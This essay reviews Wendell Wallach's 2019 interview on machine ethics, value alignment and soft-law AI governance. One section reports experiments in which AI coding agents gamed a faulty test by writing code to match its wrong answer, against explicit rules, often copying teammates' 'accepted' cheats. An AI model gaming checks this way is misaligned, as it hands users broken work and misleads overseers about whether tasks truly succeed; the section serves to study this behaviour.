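# Wendell Wallach's 2019 Interview on Machine Ethics and AI Governance

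## The interview and the field of machine ethics

*Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* is an episode of the AI Alignment Podcast, an interview series about how to make advanced artificial intelligence do what people want. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large risks from new technologies, released the episode on 15 November 2019, and it runs a little over an hour. The host, Lucas Perry, interviewed Wendell Wallach, who was a scholar at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics and one of the first people to write at length about how a machine might make moral decisions.

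The two men start with Wallach's career and then spend about a quarter of an hour on how his field, machine ethics, relates to AI alignment. They spend most of the remaining time on governance, discussing "soft law" (standards, codes of conduct and other rules that governments do not enforce as law), an international congress that Wallach was organising for April 2020, and harms such as online manipulation and the loss of truck-driving jobs. Near the end they briefly discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across most intellectual tasks, and a book Wallach was writing about what it means to be human.

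Before he worked on machine ethics, Wallach helped start two computer consulting companies, which he handed to their employees because he wanted to write. He then joined a new working group on technology and ethics at Yale, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded with Bonnie Kaplan, and about two years later he was chairing it. At a conference in Baden-Baden he met Colin Allen and Iva Smit (the transcript calls her "Eva Schmidt"), and the three began to work on what they called machine morality. Allen, a philosopher of science and mind who had studied animal cognition, told the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) that he was not an ethicist and had begun with the technical question of whether anyone could compute an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's.

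### What machine ethicists wanted to build

Machine ethics is research on building moral considerations into the decisions of computers and robots. It differs from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with their computers. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) uses driverless trains to argue for this research. A train that must choose between two occupied tracks faces the philosophers' trolley problem, but the trains of the time could not detect it. Their designers could not settle every such choice beforehand either. Hundreds of engineers work on the parts of a modern system, so often no single person or team can predict how the whole will act in a new situation. The paper concludes that such a system would need to assess for itself whether its options were ethically acceptable.

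They aimed only for machines that act as if they were moral agents, and put off the question of whether a machine could really be one. They also dismissed the idea that advanced robots would enslave or exterminate people. They illustrated the problem with an incident in which Allen's credit card was blocked. He had driven from Texas to California without using it, and the issuer's computer flagged his first attempt to buy fuel as suspicious. This was a nuisance, but an automated medical system that refused someone a life-saving operation would be much more serious.

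In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) surveyed the young field of machine ethics. They described the software of the day as "ethically blind", meaning that its decisions involved no explicit moral reasoning. In the interview, Wallach explains the book's central chart, which he, Allen and Smit had developed in earlier articles. Its two axes are autonomy and sensitivity, and the sensitivity axis runs from sensitivity to anything at all to sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer has neither autonomy nor sensitivity, so it sits at the origin. A thermostat sits slightly further out because it registers the temperature and switches the heating on or off by itself.

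Curved lines across the chart mark off three regions:

- **Operational morality.** The designers can foresee more or less every situation the system will meet, and they fix its responses in advance.
- **Functional morality.** The designers can no longer foresee every situation, so the system needs some kind of ethical subroutine to weigh what it finds.
- **Full moral agency.** The system is a moral agent in the sense that a human adult is.

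Self-driving cars show how hard it can be to place a real machine on the chart. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), put today's cars in the functional region, arguing that their vision software assesses dangers and plans routes without help. Wallach was more cautious in the Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), where he said that engineers had mostly hard-coded the values of existing machines, and that cars were going to need ethical subroutines because nobody can predict everything they will meet on the road. His version fits the chart better, because a car that brakes for a pedestrian may only be doing what its engineers decided in advance. Such a car has a lot of autonomy, but autonomy alone does not move it far along the other axis.

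### Three designs for one robot

Wallach has often used the example of a robot that looks after someone at home. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he described a robot that brings a patient medicine three or four times a day, and a patient who refuses to take it. If the designers expected refusals and wrote one response, such as telling a nurse, the robot has operational morality and may need nothing more. But they might not have written a response for a patient who is confused this morning and who yesterday asked the robot not to let her skip her heart tablets. Wallach and Allen distinguished three ways of preparing a machine for such a case.

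In a top-down design, engineers program a chosen ethical theory or set of principles into the machine. They might give a care robot two principles from medical ethics, respect for the patient's decisions and concern for her health. When the patient refuses her tablets, the first principle requires the robot to take them away and the second requires it to try again, so the robot needs a ranking. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher then at Santa Clara University, examined this problem in her chapter of Wallach's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, the draft final report of a workshop series he led. She found no compelling universal rule for ranking conflicting duties. A machine that runs on rules alone will therefore sometimes freeze, choose arbitrarily, or make a grave mistake because it is too rigid.

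A bottom-up design relies on learning. Engineers might show the robot thousands of home visits and let it infer when good nurses press a patient and when they leave her alone. Nobody has to write down a ranking, and the robot can learn distinctions that no rule captures. It will also learn bad habits in the record, such as those of nurses who bully patients because the nurses are late for their next visit. Vallor also objected that a machine that has learned only the pattern of moral behaviour lacks the reasons behind it, so it could not explain to the patient's daughter why it let a dose go, or negotiate with her about the next one. Bottom-up design was mostly a hope when *Moral Machines* came out, because learning algorithms were not yet good enough.

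Hybrid designs combine the two. The engineers might forbid the robot to force a tablet on anyone or hide one in food, require it to call a person whenever a missed dose is dangerous, and let it learn the rest. Wallach and Allen thought this the most promising approach, and they saw a model for it in virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. A child begins with a few simple rules and the example of admirable people, and slowly acquires judgement. Vallor called the machine version "purely hypothetical". Researchers are still working on hybrids. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) sets out a design for an agent that learns by trial and error, with a separate component that infers its moral obligations from reasons and makes it follow them. The designers of a hybrid still have to decide which limits to fix,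 and how dangerous a missed dose must be before the robot calls for help.

### Friendly AI and value alignment

Another group working on machine morality focused on superintelligent systems, ones far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "friendly AI" for the problem of making such a system safe and beneficial. His organisation, the Singularity Institute, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Wallach, this group took very high intelligence as given and asked how to tame it, while the machine ethicists were looking for first steps and expected machines to improve gradually. Some machine ethicists doubted the other group's premise. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) said he was sceptical of the "technological singularity", the supposed threshold at which machines suddenly surpass human intelligence.

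"Value alignment" is the later and broader name for research on making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people want or value. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, brought the term into wide use. The worry is that any goal people can write down leaves out most of what they mean. Vallor gave the example of a robot barista that is told to get coffee to customers as fast as possible and finds that the fastest way is to throw it at them. Russell proposed that people stop giving machines fixed goals. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which he developed with his students, a person has preferences and acts roughly in line with them. The machine's only objective is to satisfy those preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what the person does.

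A machine of this kind might serve people well and still do no moral reasoning of its own. Vallor took this to be the basic difference between the two programmes. Machine ethicists wanted the machine itself to reason with ideas such as rights, duties and justice, and many of them thought that only such a machine would be reliably safe. They doubted that anyone could translate those ideas into preferences. People generally respect an adult's freedom even at some risk to her safety, so they don't lock her in a padded room for her own good, but they do make her wear a seat belt. They can defend both judgements, but someone's present or past preferences are a poor guide to what she ought to do. The alignment researchers had a good answer to part of this. They said that machines misread what people want, and that this was the problem they were trying to solve. They also worried that a machine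 with an ethical intelligence of its own might revise its ethics in ways people would not like.

### Puerto Rico and the workshops

The two groups hardly knew of each other until January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute gathered leading AI researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss the safety of AGI. Wallach and James Moor, a philosopher of computing at Dartmouth, were the only attendees who had been active in machine ethics, and Wallach remembers himself and Moor as "backbenchers". After hearing Russell talk about value alignment, Wallach told him that it sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine morality. Wallach recalls that Russell had no idea what he meant.

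Elon Musk had pledged ten million dollars at the meeting for research on AI safety. Wallach applied for some of it with Russell and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Gary Marchant, a specialist in technology law at Arizona State University, joined them as a fourth chair. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach*, reports a recommended grant of $180,000. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, ran the project as three two-day workshops, each with 20 to 25 people. Participants included Yann LeCun of Facebook, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Nate Soares, who headed Yudkowsky's institute.

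At the first workshop, in April 2016, the participants explained their fields to one another. The second, that autumn, dealt with value alignment and machine ethics. Wallach (2017), in *Silo-Busting*, a set of slides for another Future of Life Institute conference, listed the frictions so far, including misunderstood terms and disagreement over how hard the problem was. The AI researchers thought the ethicists made everything too complicated, and the ethicists found the researchers' proposals naive. They also disagreed about priorities. Many of the ethicists feared that talk of superintelligence would draw money and attention away from harms already under way. Russell asked one workshop whether even a ten per cent chance of superintelligence within fifty years was enough to justify starting work on its safety, and everyone agreed that they should take the possibility seriously. For the third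 workshop, the organisers chose a more immediate case, digital assistants that book tables and buy airline tickets. The group saw that such assistants, once they began to deal with one another, could drift into something close to illegal collusion on the stock market.

Wallach and several colleagues presented the results in New York in December 2018, at a panel that the Carnegie Council published as *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They made three recommendations:

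- Governments, companies and research laboratories should convene an international congress on the governance of AI by November 2019.
- Universities should train scholars who know both AI and ethics, and funders should pay for as many approaches to value alignment and moral machines as possible.
- Funders should commission thorough studies of what AI will do to particular sectors, beginning with health care.

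In the report, Wallach credits the workshops with a "seminal role" in creating a community of researchers on AI safety and ethics, though he admits that nobody can measure their influence. His evidence is mostly what participants went on to do, but many of them were already rising in a fast-growing field. John Havens, who built a large programme of ethical standards at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, said he had learned a lot at the first workshop. Vallor's chapter is a more solid result. It records what each side thought the other had wrong. She saw no intrinsic conflict between them and several ways they could help each other, such as using Russell's learning methods to make rule-based systems less brittle. Wallach goes further in the interview and says that the two fields are converging. Perry is less sure, and suggests that a machine good enough at learning human preferences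 would pick up human ethics too.

### Whether to build moral machines at all

Some philosophers reject the aim of building artificial moral agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons machine ethicists usually give: that robots with moral reasoning are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, earn public trust, resist immoral use and reason better than people do, and that building them would teach people about morality. Several of these reasons appear in the 2006 article by Allen and colleagues, who called the design of such agents "necessary and inevitable". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins found none of them good enough. They argued, for example, that preventing harm is a matter of safety, and that engineers can make a machine safe without giving it morals. They wanted companies to keep artificial moral agents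 off the market until someone produced a better argument.

This objection is strong in the case of the care robot. A robot that reports every refusal to a nurse does no moral reasoning, and the family can hold a person responsible for deciding what to do next. Most of the problems in the three designs came from having the robot make that decision.

Adam Poulsen and other machine ethicists replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). One contributor objected that the pair had treated artificial moral agents as attempts to replicate human ones, when engineers mean only a machine that chooses between options by itself, within limits that people generally regard as moral. He doubted that even well-known critics of moral machines would oppose that. His reply fairly reflects what Wallach and Allen meant by functional morality. But he allowed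 that the underlying definition of an agent might be broad enough to cover a thermostat, and a moral agent defined so broadly is hard to tell from a safe machine, which is all that van Wynsberghe and Robbins were asking for.

The remaining dispute is over machines whose designers cannot foresee the situations they will face and whose owners cannot keep a person, such as a nurse, on call. Wallach proposes giving these machines some ethical sensitivity. But in 2006 he, Allen and Smit wrote that if people turned out to be unable to build or manage such agents, the right course would be to rely less on autonomous systems and have humans intervene more in their decisions.

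## Whether machines must learn ethics in stages

Perry doubted that anyone would need to build ethics into machines separately. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he asked Wallach to imagine an AI system that wants to help people and is very good at preference learning, which means inferring what people want from what they do, write and say. The system could study every book and film, observe people's behavior, and talk with them. It would then build a detailed model of what each person wants and what people in general want. The model would include "meta preferences", or preferences about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. Perry argued that this material already contains the ethical theories machine ethicists hoped to put into machines, so a system that learned all of it would learn them too.

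The argument answers some of the objections to preference learning. Vallor doubted that preferences could explain why seat belts are acceptable and padded rooms aren't. But people have written down their reasons for both judgements, and Perry's system would learn from those reasons as well as from drivers' behaviour. Engineers also wouldn't have to pick one ethical theory or rank its principles in advance, which they struggle to do in top-down designs.

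Perry assumed that the system already wants to help. Knowing people's values doesn't supply the motive to respect them, since a good con artist knows exactly what his victims value. Wallach objected to a different assumption. He said he had no problem with Perry's description except that it began with "if we had". Researchers would have to solve the lower-level problems that machine ethicists had been describing before they could build such a system. A machine would have to learn in stages what a preference is, what a norm is and how each applies in different contexts. A care robot, for example, would have to distinguish a patient's settled refusal of treatment from one made on a bad morning before it could learn much from either.

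Perry agreed that machines were far short of the abilities his system would need. Wallach said most of the researchers he met who took value alignment seriously were "tripping over relatively low level implementations". He admitted he didn't know what order the breakthroughs would come in, or how much new AI tools would change the path.

### Preferences and virtue

A year later, Wallach and Vallor (2020) made a deeper objection in *Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue*. They argued that alignment researchers favour concepts such as utility functions and preferences because computers can handle them easily, and that these concepts have no "intrinsic ethical significance". A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. The mathematics is the same whether the highest number goes to curing a disease or to spreading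 it, and a torturer can have perfectly consistent preferences. Wallach and Vallor concluded that people could be sure of safe human-level or superintelligent AI only if the machines embodied something like virtue or moral character. They thought this a better long-term goal for safety research than value alignment.

They were right that the mathematics has no intrinsic ethical significance, but that doesn't prove their conclusion. Neurons have no intrinsic ethical significance either, and kind people's brains are made of them. A utility function could likewise be part of a decent agent if it ranked outcomes well. An alignment researcher could add that giving weight to what other people want is already an ethical commitment.

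The case for virtue is stronger on trust, because nobody can consult people's preferences about a situation no one has thought of. In a Carnegie Council podcast with Wallach in January 2022, Vallor said that people gain practical wisdom, the ability to act well without a map or a rulebook, by practising virtue. *The Virtuous Machine*, a 2018 paper, had already proposed that machines might gain something similar by imitating moral exemplars, and presented this as a way to solve value alignment. If that worked, Perry's programme and Vallor's would use much the same method, though a machine that imitated only good people would learn from a smaller and better sample.

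Wallach was less hopeful. He told Vallor in the same podcast that such qualities would be "very hard, if not impossible, to imbue in our technologies". Together with the 2020 chapter, this implies that if advanced AI is safe only with something like virtue, which engineers may never be able to give it, people should either keep the important decisions for themselves or not build such systems. Wallach took the milder option, saying that humans would keep an important role.

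### The silent ethic and the book

Wallach's doubts about virtuous machines come partly from fifty years of meditation. Near the end of the 2019 interview, he described a "silent ethic". He said that mental states carry information, and that when a person considers this information in making choices, the states pass and her thoughts settle. For example, someone who keeps replaying a sharp remark she made to a colleague may learn from her unease that she owes him an apology, and the replaying stops once she apologises. Wallach thinks the resulting calm, which people call "flow" or "oneness", is a by-product of choosing well, and that people are mistaken to pursue it directly. He suggested that it might even be a foundation for virtue.

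In Wallach's account, evolution made people into integrated beings who also look for a fit with their surroundings and with one another. He was "highly skeptical" that machines would approach this kind of embodied understanding in the next hundred years. He didn't explain how he arrived at that figure, so it's best to read it as a strong hunch. The silent ethic also has a problem, because calm can mislead. A landlord may sleep soundly after turning a family away out of prejudice, and a doctor who chose rightly between two patients may lie awake for weeks.

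Wallach was putting these ideas into a book with the working title *Descartes Meets Buddha: Enlightenment for the Information Age*. He believed the outlook of the Enlightenment was collapsing under its own success, and he wanted to describe what might replace it. By June 2024 he was announcing a book called *Cloud Illusions* on his website. It appears to be the same project under a new name, since it also concerns a new ethos for the information age and includes the silent ethic. In the podcast *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach*, Byford and Wallach (2024) discussed the plan, which had by then grown into three books, on moral intelligence, self-understanding and meaning.

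The later plan includes a second idea, "trade-off ethics", which supplies some of the reasoning that the silent ethic lacks. A person who has to choose considers the drawbacks of every option as well as its benefits, then works to reduce the harm her choice will do. Vallor had challenged an earlier version in 2022, saying that a vicious person could be very good at analysing trade-offs. Wallach replied that such a person would leave out the second step, repairing the harm. Vallor answered that someone who only repairs harm takes the existing idea of a good world for granted.

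### What language models learned to judge

Language models have since provided a partial test of Perry's argument. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, and then from people's ratings of their answers. In *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, Falk quotes Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at Stuttgart who makes almost the same case as Perry. Hagendorff says a person can learn from only so many books and social experiences, while a language model "basically knows the Internet".

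Allen and colleagues had proposed a suitable test long before such models existed. In the comparative moral Turing test, judges read moral answers from a person and from a machine, and the machine passes if they consider its answers at least as good. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a version with 286 American adults. Participants read ten pairs of short passages about why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money, was or wasn't wrong. Philosophy undergraduates had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. Without knowing this, the participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every dimension, including virtue and trustworthiness. When the researchers told them a computer had written half the passages, they could pick those out more often than they would have by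 chance.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used a higher standard than undergraduates. It compared advice from GPT-4o with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

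Both studies measured what readers liked, and readers may like polished prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes that criticism in its title. Models have done less well at predicting people's own moral ratings, which is closer to what Perry had in mind. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two older OpenAI models with 940 people, who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings rose and fell with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models tended to judge good and neutral acts more generously than people did, and bad acts more harshly.

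Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, came closest to testing Wallach's lower-level problems. They suspected that the usual test stories leave the model little moral work to do, because an author has already removed everything irrelevant. In their first experiment, six models and a group of lay people responded to twelve published dilemmas, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the lay people on any of five skills, and four models did better at identifying the morally important features.

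For the second experiment, the researchers used twelve unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and left in irrelevant detail. This time, three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst; its score implies that its answer would beat a lay person's about 41 times in 100. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people, which suggests the assessors may not have been good at recognising moral insight. All six models are also old now, so the gap may have closed.

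Wallach seems to have been right about the difficulty but wrong about the order. These models could explain Kant and give popular advice on family quarrels before all of them could reliably pick out the important detail in a cluttered story. Nobody had first built them a module for norms and then one for contexts. A defender of Wallach could say that the stages occurred during training without anyone designing them. That may be true, but his claim then gives researchers little guidance about what to work on first.

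### How agents behave at work

Giving a good answer about a story is much easier than behaving well on a job. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on the conduct of 20,111 AI agents, using six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with tests to check its code, but one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

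When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had labelled each piece "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if they came in time. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled "accepted".

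Every agent's instructions included the rule, but many agents treated the label as permission to ignore it. One reasoned that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". The record also showed them code that passed when every honest solution failed, which helps explain why they copied rejected cheats too. But they copied the same cheat far more often when it was labelled "accepted", so permission seems to have mattered a great deal. This is the sort of problem Wallach meant when he said that machines would have to learn how norms apply in different contexts, and it still occurs in models that write most of their users' software without trouble.

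It's also awkward for Perry. Vaid had expected cheating to spread because people break rules more readily when they see others do it with approval, and models learn human patterns from human text. A system that learns from how people behave will learn this habit along with the better ones. Perry could reply that his system would also learn people's meta-preferences, and that most people would rather not cheat just because a colleague got away with it. But that view must have appeared thousands of times in the models' training data, and it didn't determine what they did.

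Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that alignment training may explain part of the difference, but notes that another group, working in a different setting, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems of one kind, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often agents start cheating in real work, or how they would act when someone could get hurt.

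### Principles, training and the two fields

Much of the good conduct that models show comes from deliberate effort. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett note that more capable models now tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to safety work such as training on human feedback, and say that a capable model without it doesn't show the same agreement. Yet in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people, they found that the public tends to infer good motives in a machine from its intelligence. Companies have thus had to work hard to get what Perry assumed at the start, a system that wants to help.

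Anthropic's approach combines written principles with learning. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, a long document about the values and character it wants the model to have. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. On most other matters Anthropic explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgement. During the current period of AI development, it wants Claude to prioritise supporting human oversight over its broader ethical views when the two conflict. Claude uses the document to write practice conversations, produce answers that fit the principles and rank alternative answers, and Anthropic can train later versions on this material.

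Wallach and Allen would have called this a hybrid design. It also comes close to what Wallach and Vallor wanted, since Anthropic hopes to give Claude a good character and prefers judgement to a long list of rules. Vaid's experiments can't establish whether the constitution produced the honest behaviour, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and didn't vary its training.

In 2019 Wallach predicted that machine ethics and value alignment would converge, each learning from the other. He already regarded the first alignment experiments as machine ethics experiments under another name. His prediction has held up fairly well for methods, as Claude's training shows, but less well for the researchers. In 2024 he complained to Byford that computer scientists liked to think machine ethics was "value alignment", and that very little work had been done. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*,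 found the boundaries between AI safety, alignment and machine ethics still so vague that researchers had trouble placing their own work.

Baum also argues for keeping the aims of the fields separate. He imagines that philosophers discover the one true moral theory and engineers build it into every robot. The Jones family sends its robot out for the weekly shopping, and it never comes back. It has gone to dig wells and hand out medicine, because the theory requires it to help the neediest. The robot is perfectly ethical by that theory, but it is no use to the Joneses. People want machines to be ethical, but they also want them to follow instructions and obey the law, and one research programme may not achieve all three.

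### Models that only sound moral

Wallach remains unconvinced that language models understand much. He told Byford he was surprised by how much apparent intelligence came from systems that were "just playing with language". He thought a model could pick this up from text because the language people use already contains a lot of intelligence, and that its stupid mistakes reveal the part of intelligence that language doesn't contain. The same could be true of ethics. Human writing is full of moral talk, so a model may learn to sound moral without having whatever leads a decent person to act on what she says.

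Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem" in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). They distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the morally relevant considerations). Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told his university, UAB, that current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

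*Crocodile tears*, an Ash Center paper by Sarah Hubbard and Andrei Stupu, offers some evidence of imitation. In an interview about the paper, Hubbard says that models called moral dilemmas difficult but chose the same option in 87% of them, which she takes as a sign of a hidden ranking of values. This is weak evidence that the models were only pretending to struggle, because a person with settled values may also find a choice painful and make it the same way every time.

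The best answer to Wallach comes from his own early work, which asked only that machines act as if they were moral agents. An agent that reports the faulty test 84 times out of 84 meets that standard on that task, regardless of what it understands. Wallach could still be right that embodied understanding is a century away, since these studies don't test for it, but people could have well-behaved machines long before then.

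But if a machine behaves well for the wrong reasons, one test is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Someone who tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have thought it fairly honest. Researchers can look for this weakness without first defining understanding. They can change something that should make no moral difference, such as a label on a colleague's work, and see whether the machine behaves differently.

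## Soft law and a body to coordinate it

After *Moral Machines*, Wallach wrote *A Dangerous Master* (2015), a primer on what could go wrong with new technologies, from synthetic biology to geoengineering. Its last chapter was about oversight. While he was writing it, he and Gary Marchant, the technology law specialist at Arizona State University, often lamented how hard any of these fields was to govern. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Wallach attributes this difficulty to the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma.

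The pacing problem is that discovery and innovation move much faster than legal and ethical oversight. Marchant gives the example of nanotechnology in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Fifteen years earlier, he had taken part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law would be enough, yet by 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

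David Collingridge described his dilemma in a 1980 book. A technology is easiest to regulate when it is new, but nobody knows much yet about what it will do to society. By the time people find out, they depend on it so heavily that changing its course is very hard. Wallach's example is social media, which was part of everyday life before people realised how others could use it to undermine democracy. A UN scientific panel on AI recently described the same problem, warning that by the time policymakers have clear evidence, it may be too late to act on it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

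Controlling a technology late is expensive, but it can work. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world when chemists found that they damaged the ozone layer, and governments still phased them out. Marchant and Wallach (2015) explain in *Coordinating Technology Governance* that such cases were easier because one government agency could deal with a limited group of companies and campaigners. AI affects medicine, transport, policing and employment all at once, and no agency covers all of them.

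### Soft and hard law

Wallach wants rules that people can write quickly, because of the pacing problem, and change easily, because the Collingridge dilemma means early rules are likely to be wrong. Much soft law fits that description. He counts standards, codes of conduct, laboratory procedures and the conditions that insurers attach to their policies as soft law, whereas hard law consists of the statutes and regulations that governments enact and enforce. Marchant's *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* extends soft law to include coding machine ethics into AI systems. By that definition, the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude is a form of governance as well as a training method.

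Anyone can propose soft law, and its users can drop it when the technology changes. It can also be applied easily across borders because it belongs to no jurisdiction. But Wallach admits that rival groups produce competing codes, and that those who break them can seldom be punished. Marchant and Wallach add that companies can decline to take part, and that the public loses the chance to comment that formal rule-making provides.

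Wallach says some problems need hard law, which can compel compliance. He finds Europeans more willing to use it because they think firm prohibitions push developers to invent something better. Americans tend to fear that such prohibitions will stifle innovation.

### The governance coordinating committee

By 2015, nanotechnology had more than a dozen significant soft-law programmes but no one to reconcile them. Over coffee, Marchant and Wallach stopped complaining and asked what they would propose if they had any influence. They came up with the idea of a governance coordinating committee, which they compared to an orchestra conductor.

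Each committee would deal with one technology, and its own staff would collect the laws, standards and codes that applied to the field, publish them in one place, and look for gaps and contradictions. With drones, for example, the staff might notice that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace, was not going to deal with privacy. They would then bring together industry, legislators and campaigners to work out who should. In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, Wallach and Marchant (2018) added that the committee would warn of new problems that no existing programme covered, and score programmes on how well they met their own goals. By then they wanted a global committee for AI, with national and regional ones to complement it.

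Everyone with a stake could take part, which might mean hundreds of organisations. A steering committee would include people from government, industry, campaign groups and the sciences, as well as concerned citizens. Marchant and Wallach hoped that a respected retired leader would take on founding a committee as a personal mission.

Marchant and Wallach saw four ways to fund the coordinating body. A legislature or a private foundation could pay for it. Government and industry could share the cost, as the Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers do for the Health Effects Institute. Companies could also pay membership fees, but Marchant and Wallach thought industry money alone would probably create conflicts of interest. The International Council on Nanotechnology, the closest precedent they found, had charged its industry members $50,000 a year, and some campaign groups were reluctant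 to join as a result.

The committee would have no legal powers and would depend on its credibility. Marchant and Wallach admitted that this was circular, since a body gains influence when companies and ministries listen to it, and they listen mostly to bodies that already have influence.

In 2018 they looked for ways to use other institutions' powers to enforce soft law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it counts a broken public commitment as deception. It could therefore pursue a company that signed a code on AI and then ignored it. In an injury lawsuit, a court can use a widely accepted standard to judge whether the company took enough care. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore such standards, and governments can refuse to buy from them. Leading scientific journals already do something similar with stem cell research,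 which they publish only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards.

In the interview, Wallach says the committee would try feasible technical solutions first, then self-governance by companies, then soft law, and finally hard law. The 2015 article had put soft law before hard law, and the 2018 paper added engineering and changes in social norms ahead of both.

### An opaque system in a hospital

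Wallach and Marchant suggested that a first global congress should deal with neural networks whose makers can't explain how the networks produce their results. For example, hospitals might begin to use such a system to predict which patients can safely go home.

The committee's staff would first ask the engineers whether they could make the system's predictions explainable, or at least find out whether its training data had biased it. Wallach and Marchant warn that engineers often propose technical fixes that aren't feasible, so the staff would check the cost and the likely delay. The engineers might find and correct a bias against older patients but still be unable to explain any single prediction.

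The staff would next ask the makers to test the system on each hospital's own patients before selling it. If most agreed but one low-priced competitor refused, the committee would turn to soft law and bring doctors, patients, hospitals and makers together to write a standard. Wallach and Marchant wanted guidelines on which systems need no transparency, which must pass tests first, and where nobody should use an opaque system. A system that predicts discharges would probably need tests. Insurers could then refuse to cover hospitals that bought an untested system, which would put pressure on the competitor through its customers. If that failed, the committee would ask the legislature for a law. Marchant and Wallach expected legislators to be receptive, because the committee would have tried everything else first.

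This order makes sense if a failed remedy is noticed quickly, but in the hospital it might not be. A patient who goes home too early may die weeks later without anyone connecting the death to the prediction. Meanwhile, more hospitals buy the system and reorganise their wards around it, which leaves them in the dilemma Collingridge described. A deadline for each step would help, but neither paper sets one.

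### From Prague to a global observatory

Wallach told Perry that people always called the committee a great idea and said that somebody should do it. Nobody did, so he helped to organise the International Congress for the Governance of AI, which was due to meet in Prague from 16 to 18 April 2020. He planned six expert workshops to identify promising mechanisms, and votes at the congress to see which mechanisms had overwhelming support. He made a special effort to include China and poorer countries, because no existing initiative included all the stakeholders.

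The pandemic forced the organisers to cancel the meeting six weeks beforehand, and they held two online sessions in 2021 instead. At the first, which the Carnegie Council published as *Catalyzing Cooperation*, Wallach said that three expert groups had met and that the one at Stanford had produced the main proposal, a Global Governance Network for AI. It would help existing initiatives to cooperate and give a voice to people whose lives AI would affect. The organisers didn't expect the network to have enforcement powers at first. Wallach regretted that the participants could only give presentations and couldn't debate in person. The votes in Prague, which would have shown how much support the network had, never took place.

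The number of lists of AI principles also grew, from more than 53 by Wallach's count in 2019 to more than 150 in counts he was citing by 2021. A 2022 policy brief for the T20, a group of think tanks that advises the G20, took up his proposal. It cited Wallach and Marchant and called for a G20 coordinating committee for AI.

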